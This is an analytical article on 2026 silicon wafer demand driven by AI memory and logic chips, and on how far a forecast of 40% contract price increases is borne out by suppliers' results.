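Some newer flash memory uses two wafers, while older designs put the memory cells and their control circuits on one. Japan's Kioxia now makes the cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two face to face. The Chinese flash maker YMTC has bonded wafers from the start. Separate wafers let the manufacturer choose the best process for each part, since the high temperatures that help form the cells can damage the control circuits.

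Bonding does not quite double the number of wafers needed for each bit, because moving the control circuits to a separate wafer can free some space for cells. But if the 200,000 additional flash wafers a month in SUMCO's estimate were all cell wafers, and each needed a second wafer for its control circuits, that would add another 200,000 a month. Hashimoto said that bonding needs fairly advanced wafers and that Chinese wafer makers could not easily supply them, though he has an interest in playing down these competitors.

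Logic chips that receive their power from the back also need a second wafer. The chip maker builds the transistors on one wafer, bonds it face down to a carrier wafer and grinds away nearly all of the original silicon. It then adds the power wiring to the exposed back, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front. The carrier stays in the finished chip as support, so the chip maker cannot reuse it.

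Intel's 18A process works this way, but few chips did in mid-2026. The potential effect is larger. Hashimoto estimated that the industry used about 500,000 wafers a month for logic chips at 5 nanometres and below. If all of them needed a carrier, demand for 12-inch wafers would rise by about 7%, based on shipments of roughly 90 million wafers in 2025, or 7.5 million a month. (This takes SEMI's total for the year and assumes that the 12-inch share was still 76%.)

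### Silicon inside the package

An AI processor and its HBM stacks usually sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that carries data between them. In many packages the interposer is a single piece of silicon. It has few or no transistors, but it has to be larger than all the chips on top of it combined, so only a few fit on a wafer.

Packaging companies also use wafers as temporary carriers. They grind chips and interposers down to less than a tenth of a millimetre, and a wafer that thin would bend or crack without support. Temporary carriers can be made of glass instead of silicon and can usually be reused after cleaning, so they add much less to wafer demand than the permanent carriers in chips powered from the back.

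Interposers add little as well. Eight million accelerators a year, each with a silicon interposer 55 mm square, would need a little over half a million wafers, about 0.6% of world 12-inch shipments. Some newer packages use even less silicon because they replace the full interposer with small silicon bridges set in a cheaper material. Packaging has affected wafer demand more by limiting AI chip production than by using wafers. In November 2025, Hashimoto said a lack of packaging capacity was one reason his customers had made fewer AI chips than they expected.

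### The wafer area behind one accelerator

A rough estimate for one accelerator, modelled on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, shows how these uses compare. Micron began shipping HBM4, the latest generation of HBM, for that platform in March 2026. Each HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes (GB) in 12 layers, according to Borecraft's *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*, and the estimate assumes eight stacks, or 288 GB.

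Micron says its modules allow over 50 terabytes of ordinary DRAM in a rack of servers. Divided among 72 accelerators, that is about 700 GB each. The chip sizes and the shares of working chips are assumptions.

| Part | Assumptions | 12-inch wafers per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Two chips of 800 mm², 64 to a wafer, 70% usable | 0.04 |
| HBM | Eight stacks of 12 memory chips and one base chip; 130 mm² per chip, 485 to a wafer; 80% of chips and 78% of stacks work | 0.34 |
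| Interposer | One piece of silicon 55 mm square, 15 to a wafer | 0.07 |
| Ordinary DRAM | 700 GB, at a third of the wafer area per GB that HBM needs | 0.26 |
| Total | | 0.71 |

The accelerator and its memory use about 0.7 of a wafer, or 78 square inches. This total excludes flash storage, networking chips and the server's main processors. The HBM figure depends heavily on how many chips and stacks work, and would fall to 0.21 of a wafer if all of them did.

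The processor is the expensive part, but it accounts for only about 6% of the silicon. About 90% is memory or interposer, which chip makers mainly build on polished wafers. This helps explain why AI demand could tighten the market for polished wafers more than for epitaxial ones.

SUMCO estimated that the industry was using 200,000 to 250,000 wafers a month for HBM in late 2025, or 2.4 to 3 million a year. That is enough for about 7 to 9 million accelerators of this size. Many of the accelerators sold in 2025 had less memory, so the actual number was probably higher.

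Eight million accelerators at 0.71 wafers each require 5.7 million wafers, or about 620 million square inches of silicon. This is around 6% of the 12-inch wafers shipped in 2025 and 5% of all wafer area. An error in the HBM assumptions would affect this total less than it would affect the figure for a single accelerator, because if each accelerator needed less silicon for HBM, the same number of HBM wafers would supply more accelerators.

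### How much of the growth comes from AI

SUMCO's 20% figure for AI's share of its 12-inch revenue dates from November 2025, and the current share is probably higher. The figure is also an imperfect measure of AI because Hashimoto counted HBM and all logic chips at 5 nanometres and below, including the main processors in expensive phones, but left out the ordinary DRAM and flash in AI servers.

These advanced wafers made up a much smaller share of 12-inch shipments than of SUMCO's revenue. Hashimoto estimated that the whole industry used 600,000 to 700,000 of them a month, or 8 to 9% of 12-inch shipments. SUMCO's revenue share was higher because it supplies a large part of the advanced logic market and charges more for those wafers. Based on his February estimate for all DRAM in AI servers, AI's share of 12-inch shipments was between about 7%, if none of the advanced logic wafers were for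 AI, and 15%, if all of them were.

AI accounts for a tenth of demand for 12-inch wafers, but forecasts for other products suggest that it accounts for most of the growth. SUMCO expected demand to reach close to 10 million wafers a month by 2028, about 2.5 million more than the industry shipped in 2025. It estimated that AI servers would add about 1 million DRAM wafers and 200,000 flash wafers a month, though over a slightly longer period. Phones used fewer than a million wafers a month and would add only about 100,000 between 2024 and 2028, partly because they send much of their AI work to data centres. SUMCO expected almost no growth from PCs and tablets.

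Micron said in March 2026 that data centres would account for over half of the industry's demand for DRAM and flash bits for the first time that year. In June it said that shipments of memory bits to data centres would more than double between 2024 and 2026. It also expected total DRAM bits to grow by a little over 20% in each of the two years, or about 50% in total.

If the industry shipped 100 units of DRAM in 2024, it would therefore ship about 150 in 2026. Data centres would take at least 75 of those, up from about 37 at most, and so account for at least three-quarters of the growth. Shipments to everyone else would rise by at most about 10% a year. Improvements in bits per wafer could cover most or all of that increase, so nearly all the additional DRAM wafers would be for data centres. This assumes that data centres take about the same share of DRAM as they do of DRAM and flash combined.

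Some of the growth in data centre demand, however, came from companies replacing old servers rather than from AI. AI also displaced other demand. Micron expected PC and phone shipments to fall in 2026, and SEMI (2026) linked the weakness in both to memory prices in its report on the second quarter. When companies build fewer PCs because memory is too expensive, they leave more silicon for AI servers, so total wafer demand rises by less than the amount AI uses.

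Cars and industrial equipment also added to demand for wafers. SEMI said that demand from both was recovering by mid-2026. Newer cars contain more chips. Micron says that a car with advanced driver assistance has over five times as much memory and storage as an average one, and that such cars would more than double their share of the market in 2026, to over 20%. But this recovery mostly involves older kinds of chip, many of them made on 8-inch wafers, so it cannot explain a shortage of 12-inch polished wafers for memory.

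Total wafer shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 3,573 million square inches, up 7.4% from a year earlier. They rose again in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). SEMI said AI-related demand had spread beyond advanced logic and memory to power devices and photonics, which uses light to carry data. That explanation came from Ginji Yada, who chairs SEMI's silicon group and runs sales and marketing at SUMCO, so it isn't independent of SUMCO's own account.

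At the second-quarter rate, the industry would ship about 14,300 MSI in a year, 3% below the 2022 total. Overall demand for silicon was therefore strong but not unprecedented. The pressure was greatest in 12-inch wafers, especially the grades that memory makers use.

### SUMCO's record second quarter

SUMCO shipped a record number of 12-inch wafers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Sales were 113.6 billion yen, 12% higher than in the first quarter. In its half-year report, SUMCO attributed the growth in 12-inch shipments to strong demand for memory and advanced logic chips for AI and data centres. Sales to South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are based, rose 18% in the first half from a year earlier, faster than sales to any other region. Sales to China fell 10%.

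A weaker yen probably contributed to the higher sales. SUMCO's forecast for the quarter assumed 160 yen to the dollar, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), compared with 147 in the third quarter of 2025. Sales rose about 15% between those two quarters, and the weaker yen alone would have added 9% to any sales priced in dollars.

Even with record shipments, SUMCO made an operating loss of 1.1 billion yen, smaller than the 5.2 billion it lost in the first quarter and the 2.5 billion loss it had forecast. Depreciation was again the main burden. SUMCO's first-half operating result was 13.8 billion yen worse than a year earlier, and higher depreciation accounted for about 11.6 billion of that.

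SUMCO also recorded 4.1 billion yen of depreciation outside its operating result, up from 0.7 billion. Japanese companies often do this for idle equipment. If that is the reason, SUMCO had more unused equipment in the first half of 2026 than a year before, even as its 12-inch shipments set a record. Some of that equipment may have been for 8-inch or smaller wafers. Hashimoto had also said in November that SUMCO's older 12-inch plants were losing work as its new ones filled up.

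SUMCO expected to break even in the third quarter and to run at full capacity in the fourth, so it still had some room to increase output in mid-2026.

### How stocking up can exaggerate demand

Some of SUMCO's customers were increasing their wafer stocks in the second quarter because they worried about supply, while others were still reducing theirs. Quartr's *GlobalWafers (6488) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that stocks held by GlobalWafers' customers were returning to normal and that more customers wanted assurance that the company would have capacity for them.

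When chip makers build up stocks of wafers, their orders exceed what they use, so wafer makers see inflated demand. Suppose a chip maker uses 100,000 wafers a month and keeps 45 days' supply, or 150,000 wafers. If it hears that wafers may run short and decides to hold 90 days' supply within six months, it has to buy an extra 150,000 wafers, or 25,000 a month. Its orders rise by 25% even though it isn't making any more chips.

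Once the chip maker has the stock it wants, its orders drop from 125,000 a month to 100,000. If it later decides that 45 days of stock was enough and spends six months using up the extra, its orders fall to 75,000. Wafer makers would see demand rise by a quarter and then fall by 40% from its peak, even though the chip maker used 100,000 wafers a month throughout.

A much smaller change in stocks across the industry would distort the figures. If all users of 12-inch wafers raised their stocks from 45 days' supply to 60 over six months, they would buy an extra 3.75 million wafers. This would lift shipments by about 8%, slightly more than the growth SEMI reported for all wafers in the second quarter.

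The timing of orders can give a misleading picture of demand even without a shortage. Shipments of 12-inch wafers jumped in the second quarter of 2025, but SUMCO said on its August 2025 earnings call that it thought real demand had been about the same in both of the first two quarters. Some companies whose financial year ended in March had held back sales to start the new year strongly.

It is hard to tell whether changes in customers' stocks made orders overstate or understate demand in mid-2026. Where makers of older logic chips were still using up surplus stock, their orders understated demand. If memory makers were among the customers stocking up, orders for polished wafers would have overstated demand just as suppliers were preparing to negotiate 2027 prices.

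Stocking may explain only part of the increase. Memory makers were building new factories that will need wafers for years, and by June Micron had signed 16 customer agreements with minimum-volume clauses to support that expansion. The agreements cover about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its flash, and most of the large ones last five years. But wafer makers had similar commitments from chip makers in 2022, and many of those chip makers later postponed their deliveries.

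## The price rises of summer 2026 and the September forecast

The first wafer price increases of 2026 had little to do with AI. Wafer Works, a Taiwanese company that makes mostly smaller wafers, raised its 6-inch prices at the start of the year. In a June report by 林, the company said 6-inch wafers were scarce because SUMCO, Siltronic and others had cut back or closed their 6-inch lines. It denied that AI was directly taking capacity from older kinds of chip.

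Prices for larger wafers took longer to start rising. GlobalWafers thought wafer prices were reaching their lowest point in the first quarter of 2026, Chen reports in *GlobalWafers sees 1Q26 silicon wafer prices bottoming as global capacity boosts revenue*. In May, SUMCO's new president, Jiro Ryuta, would tell analysts only that "it isn't the case that the only direction for prices is down", according to the anonymous Korean compilation *웨이퍼 3사(SUMCO, Shin-Etsu, GlobalWafers) LTA 만기 및 가격 협상 타임라인*.

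By late June, three months before the forecast, the 12-inch lines at Formosa Sumco, SUMCO's Taiwanese joint venture, were full. The company had begun talks about raising prices in the second half of the year, but even though it had no spare capacity, customers would not accept as large an increase as it wanted. GlobalWafers was also negotiating prices and said it needed to cover higher energy, freight and material costs.

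### The July letters and the August increase

Three large wafer makers sent customers price-increase letters in July, according to *晶圓需求大增！「3檔」漲價循環啟動* (2026), published by the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 on 6 October. A spot buyer must pay the new price, bargain or go elsewhere, but a customer with a fixed-price agreement can ignore the letter until the agreement ends, when the new price becomes the supplier's opening offer.

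This account appeared three months after the letters, and at least one of its figures looks imprecise. It gives the five leading makers over 90% of the market, while NIST and 李 put their share of 12-inch wafers at about 80%. GlobalWafers' own statements are more cautious. Chen (2026) reported in *GlobalWafers says AI demand is lifting utilization* that the company said in early August it had begun a new round of talks on long-term agreements and that tighter supply could push spot prices up in the second half of the year. If suppliers did send letters in July, the increases had probably not yet spread through the spot market.

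GlobalWafers' second-quarter results did not yet show a general rise in wafer prices. Revenue was NT$15.21 billion, 8.8% more than in the first quarter but 5% less than a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES's *AI需求推升產能滿載 環球晶新LTA啟動、2H26現貨價看漲* (2026). World wafer shipments grew 7.4% over the same year. Exchange rates and a different mix of products may explain part of the gap between revenue and shipments.

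On 24 August, 三立新聞網's *矽晶圓三年來首度喊漲10%！環球晶、台勝科、合晶喜吃香* (2026) reported the first price increase in more than three years to cover 6-, 8- and 12-inch wafers. Suppliers were already charging new prices for 12-inch polished wafers but still negotiating over the smaller sizes. Formosa Sumco's shares briefly rose by the Taiwanese exchange's daily limit.

The size of the August increase is uncertain. 三立新聞網 reported double-digit rises for some products. A month later, *部分涨幅或超50%！半导体12英寸硅片长约“涨声”起* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, described the increase as at least 10% across all three sizes. The first report is safer because it is earlier and makes a weaker claim.

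The phrase "first in three years" also needs qualifying. A June article by 张 reported that the global leaders had already raised prices twice in 2026 and that some Chinese makers had adjusted theirs. Both accounts can be right if the earlier increases covered only certain sizes or products, as Wafer Works' did.

Demand for the smaller sizes had its own causes. Wafer Works attributed the improvement in 8-inch orders to power chips for cars, industrial equipment and power management. By early September it had raised prices for 6-inch wafers and for some 8-inch customers, and was negotiating prices from 2027 with other 8-inch customers. 三立新聞網 oversimplified by attributing the whole August increase to AI.

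### GlobalWafers' September statements and fundraising

In September, GlobalWafers chairwoman Doris Hsu said the wafer market had entered a period of rising prices. According to 东方财富网, she said contract prices were rising along with spot prices, which she took as a sign that customers were changing their view of future supply and demand. In August, the company had discussed only possible changes in spot prices.

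Hsu also said that long-term agreements still covered a small share of GlobalWafers' capacity, because customers had only just begun to sign the new ones. In early 2022, by contrast, she had told investors that capacity was basically sold out through 2024. The small share under agreement meant that prices for much of GlobalWafers' output could rise or fall with the market in the autumn of 2026. Hsu expected the share to keep growing and said the company would plan its capacity around these commitments.

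GlobalWafers and Zhen Ding, a Taiwanese circuit board maker, both priced overseas fundraisings on 22 September, and together they raised over NT$70.6 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *單日吸金706億 這2檔後市看好？* (2026). A company selling securities benefits when investors expect its product prices to rise, so Hsu's remarks that month are not neutral evidence. She gave no percentage, but her remarks are still useful on the direction of prices, since she would have had trouble with her new investors if contract prices had been falling.

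### The forecast of 23 September

The *Commercial Times* (工商時報) published its survey the day after the fundraising. Three Chinese financial sites, 金融界, 中财网 and 东方财富网, carried nearly identical summaries. The forecast for new 12-inch contracts in 2027 was:

| Contracts | Expected price increase |
|---|---|
| Epitaxial wafers | 15–25% |
| Polished wafers | 40% or more |
| Some second-tier customers | Over 50% |

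The survey also found that prices could rise further in 2028. Analysts expected spot prices to overtake existing contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026.

"Second-tier customers" presumably means smaller chip makers, which have less bargaining power than TSMC or Samsung. They may also have started from lower prices, so a small company that bought on the spot market during the glut could face an increase of over 50% and still pay about the same as everyone else. The figure probably refers to polished wafers, since the summaries mention these customers directly after polished wafers, though the wording is ambiguous.

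The sites that summarised the survey did not report who ran it, how many companies took part, when they answered, or whether they were wafer makers, chip makers or distributors. The Chinese term, 业界调查, can mean anything from a formal questionnaire to a reporter's calls to a few industry contacts. The wide range of 15–25%, the open-ended "40% or more" and the lack of a sample size fit informal calls better than a formal questionnaire.

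It matters who answered the survey, because a wafer maker asking for a 40% increase would like its customers to read that 40% is the going rate, while a chip maker has little to gain from saying so. If most of the answers came from suppliers, the survey recorded the increases they were asking for, and the June talks at Formosa Sumco showed that customers could still hold out for less.

Later reports added no independent evidence, and some left out important details. *AI吃光晶圆产能！2027年涨价40%+、2028年还要涨* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, claimed in its headline that AI had used up wafer capacity and that prices would rise by over 40% in 2027 and again in 2028. The headline omitted that the forecast applied only to new contracts for polished wafers, and it turned "room for" an increase in 2028 into a prediction. TweakTown's headline kept "polished" and "could" but also left out the limit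 to new contracts. 林's guide for investors, published in November, specified both new contracts and polished wafers.

三立新聞網's *12吋矽晶圓長線需求旺 帶動台廠7雄* (2026) reported on the same day as the *Commercial Times* that spot prices were climbing and that market participants saw potential for higher contract prices in 2027. Like the survey, it points to rising prices, but it may well draw on the same conversations in the Taiwanese industry, so it adds little support for the 40% figure.

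### Forty per cent above what?

The summaries don't give the starting price for the 40% increase. The plainest reading is that the new contract price would be 40% above the price in the contract it replaces. But some respondents may have compared the new price with what customers were paying in September, or with the lowest price during the glut.

Suppose an old contract fixed the price of a polished wafer at $100 and the spot price had fallen to $80 by the end of 2025, roughly the discount that SEMI's averages imply for spot buyers that year. If the August increase then added 10%, the spot price in September would be $88, still $12 below the contract price.

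| Starting price for the 40% | New contract price | Change from the old contract |
|---|---|---|
| Old contract, $100 | $140 | +40% |
| Spot price in September, $88 | $123 | +23% |
| Spot price at the end of 2025, $80 | $112 | +12% |

These illustrative prices show that the same forecast could mean anything from a modest correction to the steepest annual increase in the industry's recent history. Even during the shortage of 2017 and 2018, SUMCO's increases took two years to total 40%.

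The forecast for spot prices makes the highest reading harder to accept. If spot prices only start to exceed old contract prices in the fourth quarter, a polished wafer in this example would then cost a little over $100 on the spot market. A chip maker that signed at $140 would be paying nearly 40% more than the spot price. It might still sign if it expected spot prices to climb much further in 2027, or if it feared that it could not get enough wafers at any price, since an idle production line loses it far more money than an expensive wafer does. But it would need much less concern about price or supply to sign at $112 or $123.

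The spot forecast was for 12-inch wafers in general, so polished wafers may have been rising faster. Many customers had renegotiated their pandemic contracts during the glut, so the "existing contract price" may already have been well below the 2022 level. If a contract price had been cut by 15%, a 40% increase would leave it only 19% above the original (0.85 × 1.40 = 1.19).

It is also unclear whether the 40% includes the August increase. If prices rose 10% in August and the 40% includes that rise, suppliers in September still needed to raise prices another 27% (1.40 ÷ 1.10). If the 40% comes on top of that 10%, the total increase is 54%.

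SEMI's average wafer price was $0.88 per square inch in 2025, and a 40% increase would raise it to $1.23. That would be above SEMI's 2011 average of $1.09 but 12% below its 2007 average, before adjusting for inflation. Wafer makers could therefore describe even a 40% increase as a partial return to earlier prices, as SUMCO did in 2018.

### From new contracts to the average price

How much the average price rises depends on how many customers sign new contracts for 2027. The increase in the average is

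s·g + (1 − s)·h

where s is the share of wafer purchases that moves to new contracts, g is the price increase in those contracts, and h is the increase on everything else. The shares should be shares of spending at the old prices, since an expensive wafer counts for more in the average than a cheap one.

If 30% of volume moves to new contracts at 40% more, and the rest costs 5% more, the average rises by 15.5%:

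0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 5% = 12% + 3.5% = 15.5%

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes all the wafers started at the same price, so volume and spending shares are equal. The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, with g kept at 40%.

| Share on new contracts (s) | Rest unchanged | Rest up 5% | Rest up 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 8.5% | 22% |
| 30% | 12% | 15.5% | 26% |
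| 50% | 20% | 22.5% | 30% |
| 80% | 32% | 33% | 36% |

When few customers sign new contracts, the average price depends mostly on h. GlobalWafers is in this position if Hsu is right that long-term agreements still cover little of its capacity. Its average price could then rise quickly in 2027 even with few new agreements, if prices for spot and short-term orders rise. A supplier's average price would change much less if most of its output were tied to unexpired fixed-price contracts.

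SUMCO and Shin-Etsu, which make about half of all 12-inch wafers, are probably closer to that position. According to the Korean compilation, GlobalWafers started its contract talks in the second quarter of 2025, about a year before SUMCO did. If the compilation's dates are roughly right, much of the repricing will happen in 2028.

Staggered contracts could also produce the further rise in 2028 without any new increase in contract prices. In the example above, if another 30% of volume moves to the new contract price in 2028 as old contracts expire, and no other prices change, the average would rise by a further 9%. "Room for further rises in 2028" may refer only to this effect, although the summaries suggest that new contract prices could also go up again.

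Analysts following GlobalWafers expected far more. According to 三立新聞網's report on the fundraising, they expected the company's average 12-inch price to rise 32.6% in 2027 and another 36.9% in 2028, a combined increase of 82% (1.326 × 1.369 = 1.815). They expected earnings per share to more than double, from NT$59.9 in 2027 to NT$133.9 in 2028.

Under the formula, if new contract prices rose 40% and all other prices rose 5%, GlobalWafers would have to move 79% of its 12-inch sales to new contracts to raise its average 12-inch price by 32.6% in 2027. If all other prices rose 20%, the share needed would still be 63%. GlobalWafers also sells epitaxial wafers, for which the survey's forecast was a rise of only 15–25%. If half its 12-inch sales were polished wafers at 40% more and half were epitaxial wafers at 20% more, the average price would rise only 30%, even if every customer paid the new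 price from the first day of the year.

The analysts must therefore have assumed steeper increases than the survey's headline figures, or a shift towards more expensive wafers. The second is plausible because the company is expanding in Texas and could charge more for wafers made in the United States. A company's average selling price also rises when it sells a larger share of its more expensive wafers, even if the price of each type stays the same. Either way, the estimate of 32.6% doesn't independently confirm the 40% forecast.

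### Demand, expiring contracts and higher costs

东方财富网's summary gives three reasons for the increase: chip makers are expanding both AI logic and memory production, some contracts signed during the pandemic expire in 2026 and 2027, and wafer makers' costs have risen. Only the first, which raises demand, can explain an increase as large as 40%.

When a contract ends, the price can rise or fall. If the pandemic agreements had ended in mid-2025, when spot wafers were cheaper than contract wafers, most customers would have demanded a cut. The expiry of these agreements helps explain why the increase would come in 2027.

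Rising costs are a more likely cause. According to 东方财富网, materials, electricity and plant construction had all become much more expensive over the previous two or three years, and the industry expected new contract prices to rise by at least 10% as a result. In *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging*, Chen (2026) added two more recent causes, the conflict in the Middle East, which raised energy and material costs, and tighter Chinese controls on exports of strategic minerals. Chip makers use some of the materials on Chen's list, such as tungsten hexafluoride and sputtering targets, to lay down metal on wafers, so higher prices for these materials raise costs for the wafer makers' customers rather than for the wafer makers.

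If energy, freight and materials make up 40% of the price of a wafer and become 25% more expensive, the supplier needs a 10% price increase to cover them. Those costs would have to double to justify a 40% increase on their own. Construction costs and depreciation are a heavier burden, as SUMCO's losses show, but a wafer maker has to bear them whether or not its customers agree to pay more. They give it a reason to ask for higher prices and not to build another plant unless it gets them.

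Costs also don't explain why polished wafer prices would rise about twice as much as epitaxial wafer prices. Making an epitaxial wafer takes an extra step that uses more energy and gas, so if suppliers were mainly passing on their costs, epitaxial prices should rise at least as much in dollars as polished prices.

Demand from memory makers fits the pattern better, since they use mostly polished wafers and were expanding, and some were also stocking up. A lower starting point also fits better, since the glut was probably worse in polished wafers, which would have left their prices with further to recover. The forecast doesn't separate the two effects, which matters because a shortage can push prices well above the normal level at which a recovery would end.

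The timing of the shortage is the weakest part of the case. Hashimoto held that only a shortage raises wafer prices, and in May his colleague Ryuta also named supply and demand as the deciding factors. Yet in 三立新聞網's October report, institutional investors expected demand to exceed supply only in the second half of 2027, and an investment adviser cited by 林 expected the shortage in 2028. Chip makers negotiating in the autumn of 2026 would therefore be paying more because of a shortage that most forecasters still placed a year or more away. Some would do so willingly after what happened to memory prices, but others had paid for wafers they didn't need after the last shortage and had reason to wait.

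## What wafer makers have reported since October 2026

Wafer makers' results for July to September 2026 can test only part of the September forecast. The 2027 contracts had not begun, so the results could reflect only the August price increase, which customers with unexpired fixed-price contracts could ignore. If a third of a supplier's sales were at spot prices, and those prices were 10% higher for two of the three months, its average price for the quarter would rise by only about 2%:

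⅓ × 10% × ⅔ ≈ 2.2%

A change in exchange rates could easily hide that. The results are better evidence of whether demand was strong enough to support higher prices. The best evidence of whether customers were agreeing to pay more is what managers and analysts said about contract talks.

### Third-quarter shipments

The industry shipped 3,756 MSI of wafers in the third quarter, 13.4% more than a year earlier and 5.1% more than in the second quarter, according to SEMI figures reported by Evertiq. A full year at that rate would come to about 15,000 MSI, 2% above the 2022 record. SEMI's October 2025 forecast implied that the industry would not ship that much in a year until 2028.

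The increase over the third quarter of 2025 was 443 MSI, the area of about 4 million 12-inch wafers. If 12-inch wafers made up 76% of the increase, the same as their share of total area in 2024, chip makers were taking about a million more of them each month than a year before. SUMCO had expected monthly demand to grow by roughly 2.5 million wafers between 2025 and 2028, so about 40% of that growth may have come in the first year.

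This is earlier than Hashimoto's timetable, in which wafer demand would pick up only as memory makers opened new plants. GlobalWafers' chairwoman, Doris Hsu, offered an explanation on 1 September, reported in ETtoday's *環球晶徐秀蘭* (2026). She said customers were removing bottlenecks in their existing plants so they could ship more chips without waiting for their new ones. Making more chips on existing lines requires more blank wafers straight away.

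Stocking up could also explain some of the growth. If every user of 12-inch wafers had added 15 days' supply over six months, shipments would have risen by about 8%, leaving roughly 5% growth from actual use. If half of them had gone from 45 days' supply back to the 90 days that was common before the last slump, shipments would have risen by about 12.5%, nearly the whole increase. Shipment figures are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

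Some of the growth was in wafers smaller than 12 inches. SEMI credited AI and a recovery in industrial demand, including robotics, power supplies for AI servers and general-purpose industrial chips. Chip makers produce many of the chips for these uses on 8-inch or smaller wafers. SEMI said bonding and advanced packaging continued to support demand for 12-inch polished wafers. Bonding probably matters more, since packaging uses little silicon. Hsu said packaging brought GlobalWafers little revenue in 2025 and had only begun to contribute in 2026.

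### Siltronic: more wafers, little help from prices

Siltronic's sales rose to €355.4 million, up 10.5% from the second quarter, according to 4investors' *Siltronic Aktie* (2026). The firm mwb research had expected €335 million. Sales grew twice as fast as world wafer shipments, which might suggest higher prices. If Siltronic's volume had grown only as fast as the market, its average price would have risen by about 5%.

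Siltronic itself gave a different explanation, attributing the quarter's growth in volume to higher demand in the headline of its results announcement (Siltronic, 2026). An analyst note on the results, *Q3: Volumen überraschen positiv, Preisgestaltung bleibt das fehlende Puzzleteil* (2026), attributed the improvement in margins to volume and called pricing the missing piece of the puzzle. mwb research thought earnings could improve markedly from 2027 but kept its valuation unchanged because costs were rising and prices had recovered only slightly.

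Siltronic's 2026 sales forecasts followed the same pattern. In February, the company expected sales to fall by a mid-single-digit percentage. By July, it had narrowed the expected decline to low-to-mid single digits because it was selling a larger area of wafers, it said, as Ergenay (2026) reported for Reuters in *Siltronic raises sales outlook as 300 mm wafer demand stays strong*. It raised the forecast slightly again in November, and dpa-AFX's *Siltronic hebt Jahresausblick an* (2026) linked that increase to demand from AI.

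Even with the extra volume, Siltronic made another loss in the third quarter, according to IT-Times' *Siltronic-Zahlen* (2026).

Older contracts are one reason Siltronic's prices may be slow to rise. At the end of March 2026, Siltronic still held €482.5 million in customer prepayments, €24 million less than three months earlier. At that pace, the balance would last about five years, though customers may use it faster, and any new prepayments during the quarter would have offset some of the amount used. Still, a balance that large means Siltronic owes customers many wafers under existing agreements. If two-thirds of its sales stayed at fixed prices, as in 2023, and the rest became 40% more expensive, its average price would rise by only 13%.

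Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies were more positive about prices, describing wafer demand and price trends in early October as surprisingly good, according to IT-Times' *Siltronic* (2026). They and mwb research could both be right if prices for new orders were rising while most of Siltronic's customers were still paying earlier, lower prices.

### GlobalWafers: a better test of the August increase

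Rising prices should show up sooner in GlobalWafers' results, because long-term agreements cover little of its capacity. Yet its third-quarter revenue was NT$14.87 billion, down 2.3% from the second quarter and up only 2.6% from a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES's *環球晶前3季EPS近2025全年 德州新廠出貨創高、在地需求超越產能* (2026).

A fire at GlobalWafers' Italian plant makes these figures hard to interpret. Third-quarter net profit was NT$1.5 billion, down about 20% from the first quarter. Earnings per share fell about 60% from the second quarter, which 三立新聞網's *Q3獲利驟降6成！法人喊「這矽晶圓大廠」產能迎翻轉 目標價衝760元* (2026) attributed to the fire and the cost of new plants. The second-quarter comparison exaggerates the decline because the revaluation of GlobalWafers' Siltronic shares had lifted that quarter's profit.

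Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is a better guide to prices. GlobalWafers' margin fell by 0.7 percentage points to 20%. If costs had not changed, a 5% increase in its average price would have raised the margin by almost 4 points. If prices did rise that much, the fire, the new plants and other costs must have lowered the margin by about 4.5 points. That is possible, but a smaller price increase is more likely, since suppliers were still negotiating over 6- and 8-inch wafers in late August.

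The strongest sign of future pricing power came from GlobalWafers' new plant in Texas. DIGITIMES reported that the plant had record shipments and that local demand exceeded its capacity. No rival makes advanced 12-inch wafers in the United States, so GlobalWafers can probably charge more there than in Asia. The plant had little effect on 2026 results because it won't reach large volumes until 2027.

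Investors had expected more from GlobalWafers. Its profit in August was about 145% higher than a year earlier, and at the start of October 三立新聞網 reported that a Taiwanese broker saw both spot and contract prices rising and valued the shares, then trading at NT$1,085, at NT$1,400. On 5 November, two days after DIGITIMES reported the results, the shares closed at NT$564. Technology shares were falling generally, so the drop doesn't show how much confidence investors had lost in higher wafer prices. After the results, one broker raised its target to only NT$760, though it expected wafer supply to stay tight in 2027 and new long-term agreements to help.

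### Shin-Etsu and SUMCO

Shin-Etsu's operating profit from semiconductor materials rose 28% in the six months to September, according to DIGITIMES's *AI需求推升信越化學獲利 半導體材料營益增28%* (2026). The article attributed the rise to data centres and AI investment, which increased demand for wafers and other materials such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. From April to June, strong wafer shipments lifted profit from the company's broader electronic materials business to a record, according to TechNews's *矽晶圓出貨強勁 信越化學「電子材料」獲利創新高* (2026).

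Profit can grow this much without any increase in prices. For example, a business with sales of 100, variable costs of 40 and fixed costs of 30 makes a profit of 30. If it sells 14% more at the same prices, its profit rises 28%, to 38.4. Raising prices 8.4% and selling the same amount would have the same effect. World wafer shipments grew 7.4% and 13.4% in the two quarters of Shin-Etsu's half-year, so volume could account for much of the profit growth. Photoresist and other products may account for some of the rest.

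On 12 November, Phelix Lee of Morningstar summed up SUMCO's position in a report title: the company saw supply starting to tighten, but prices were still too low to justify long-term agreements. The survey had forecast increases of 40% or more seven weeks earlier.

### Are producers signing new agreements?

Lee went further in a second note that day, writing that wafer producers in general "Rule Out Imminent Long-Term Agreements". He had been more hopeful in August, when he wrote that interest in such agreements was emerging. His preferred share then was Sino-American Silicon Products, GlobalWafers' parent company.

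By contrast, Hsu of GlobalWafers had said on 1 September that some of the contract talks the company began that summer were nearly finished and others were continuing, though company policy prevented her from disclosing the price changes. She expected prices and volumes to rise over the next two years. Later that month she said customers had begun to sign contracts, and 三立新聞網 reported that analysts regarded rising contract prices as an established trend.

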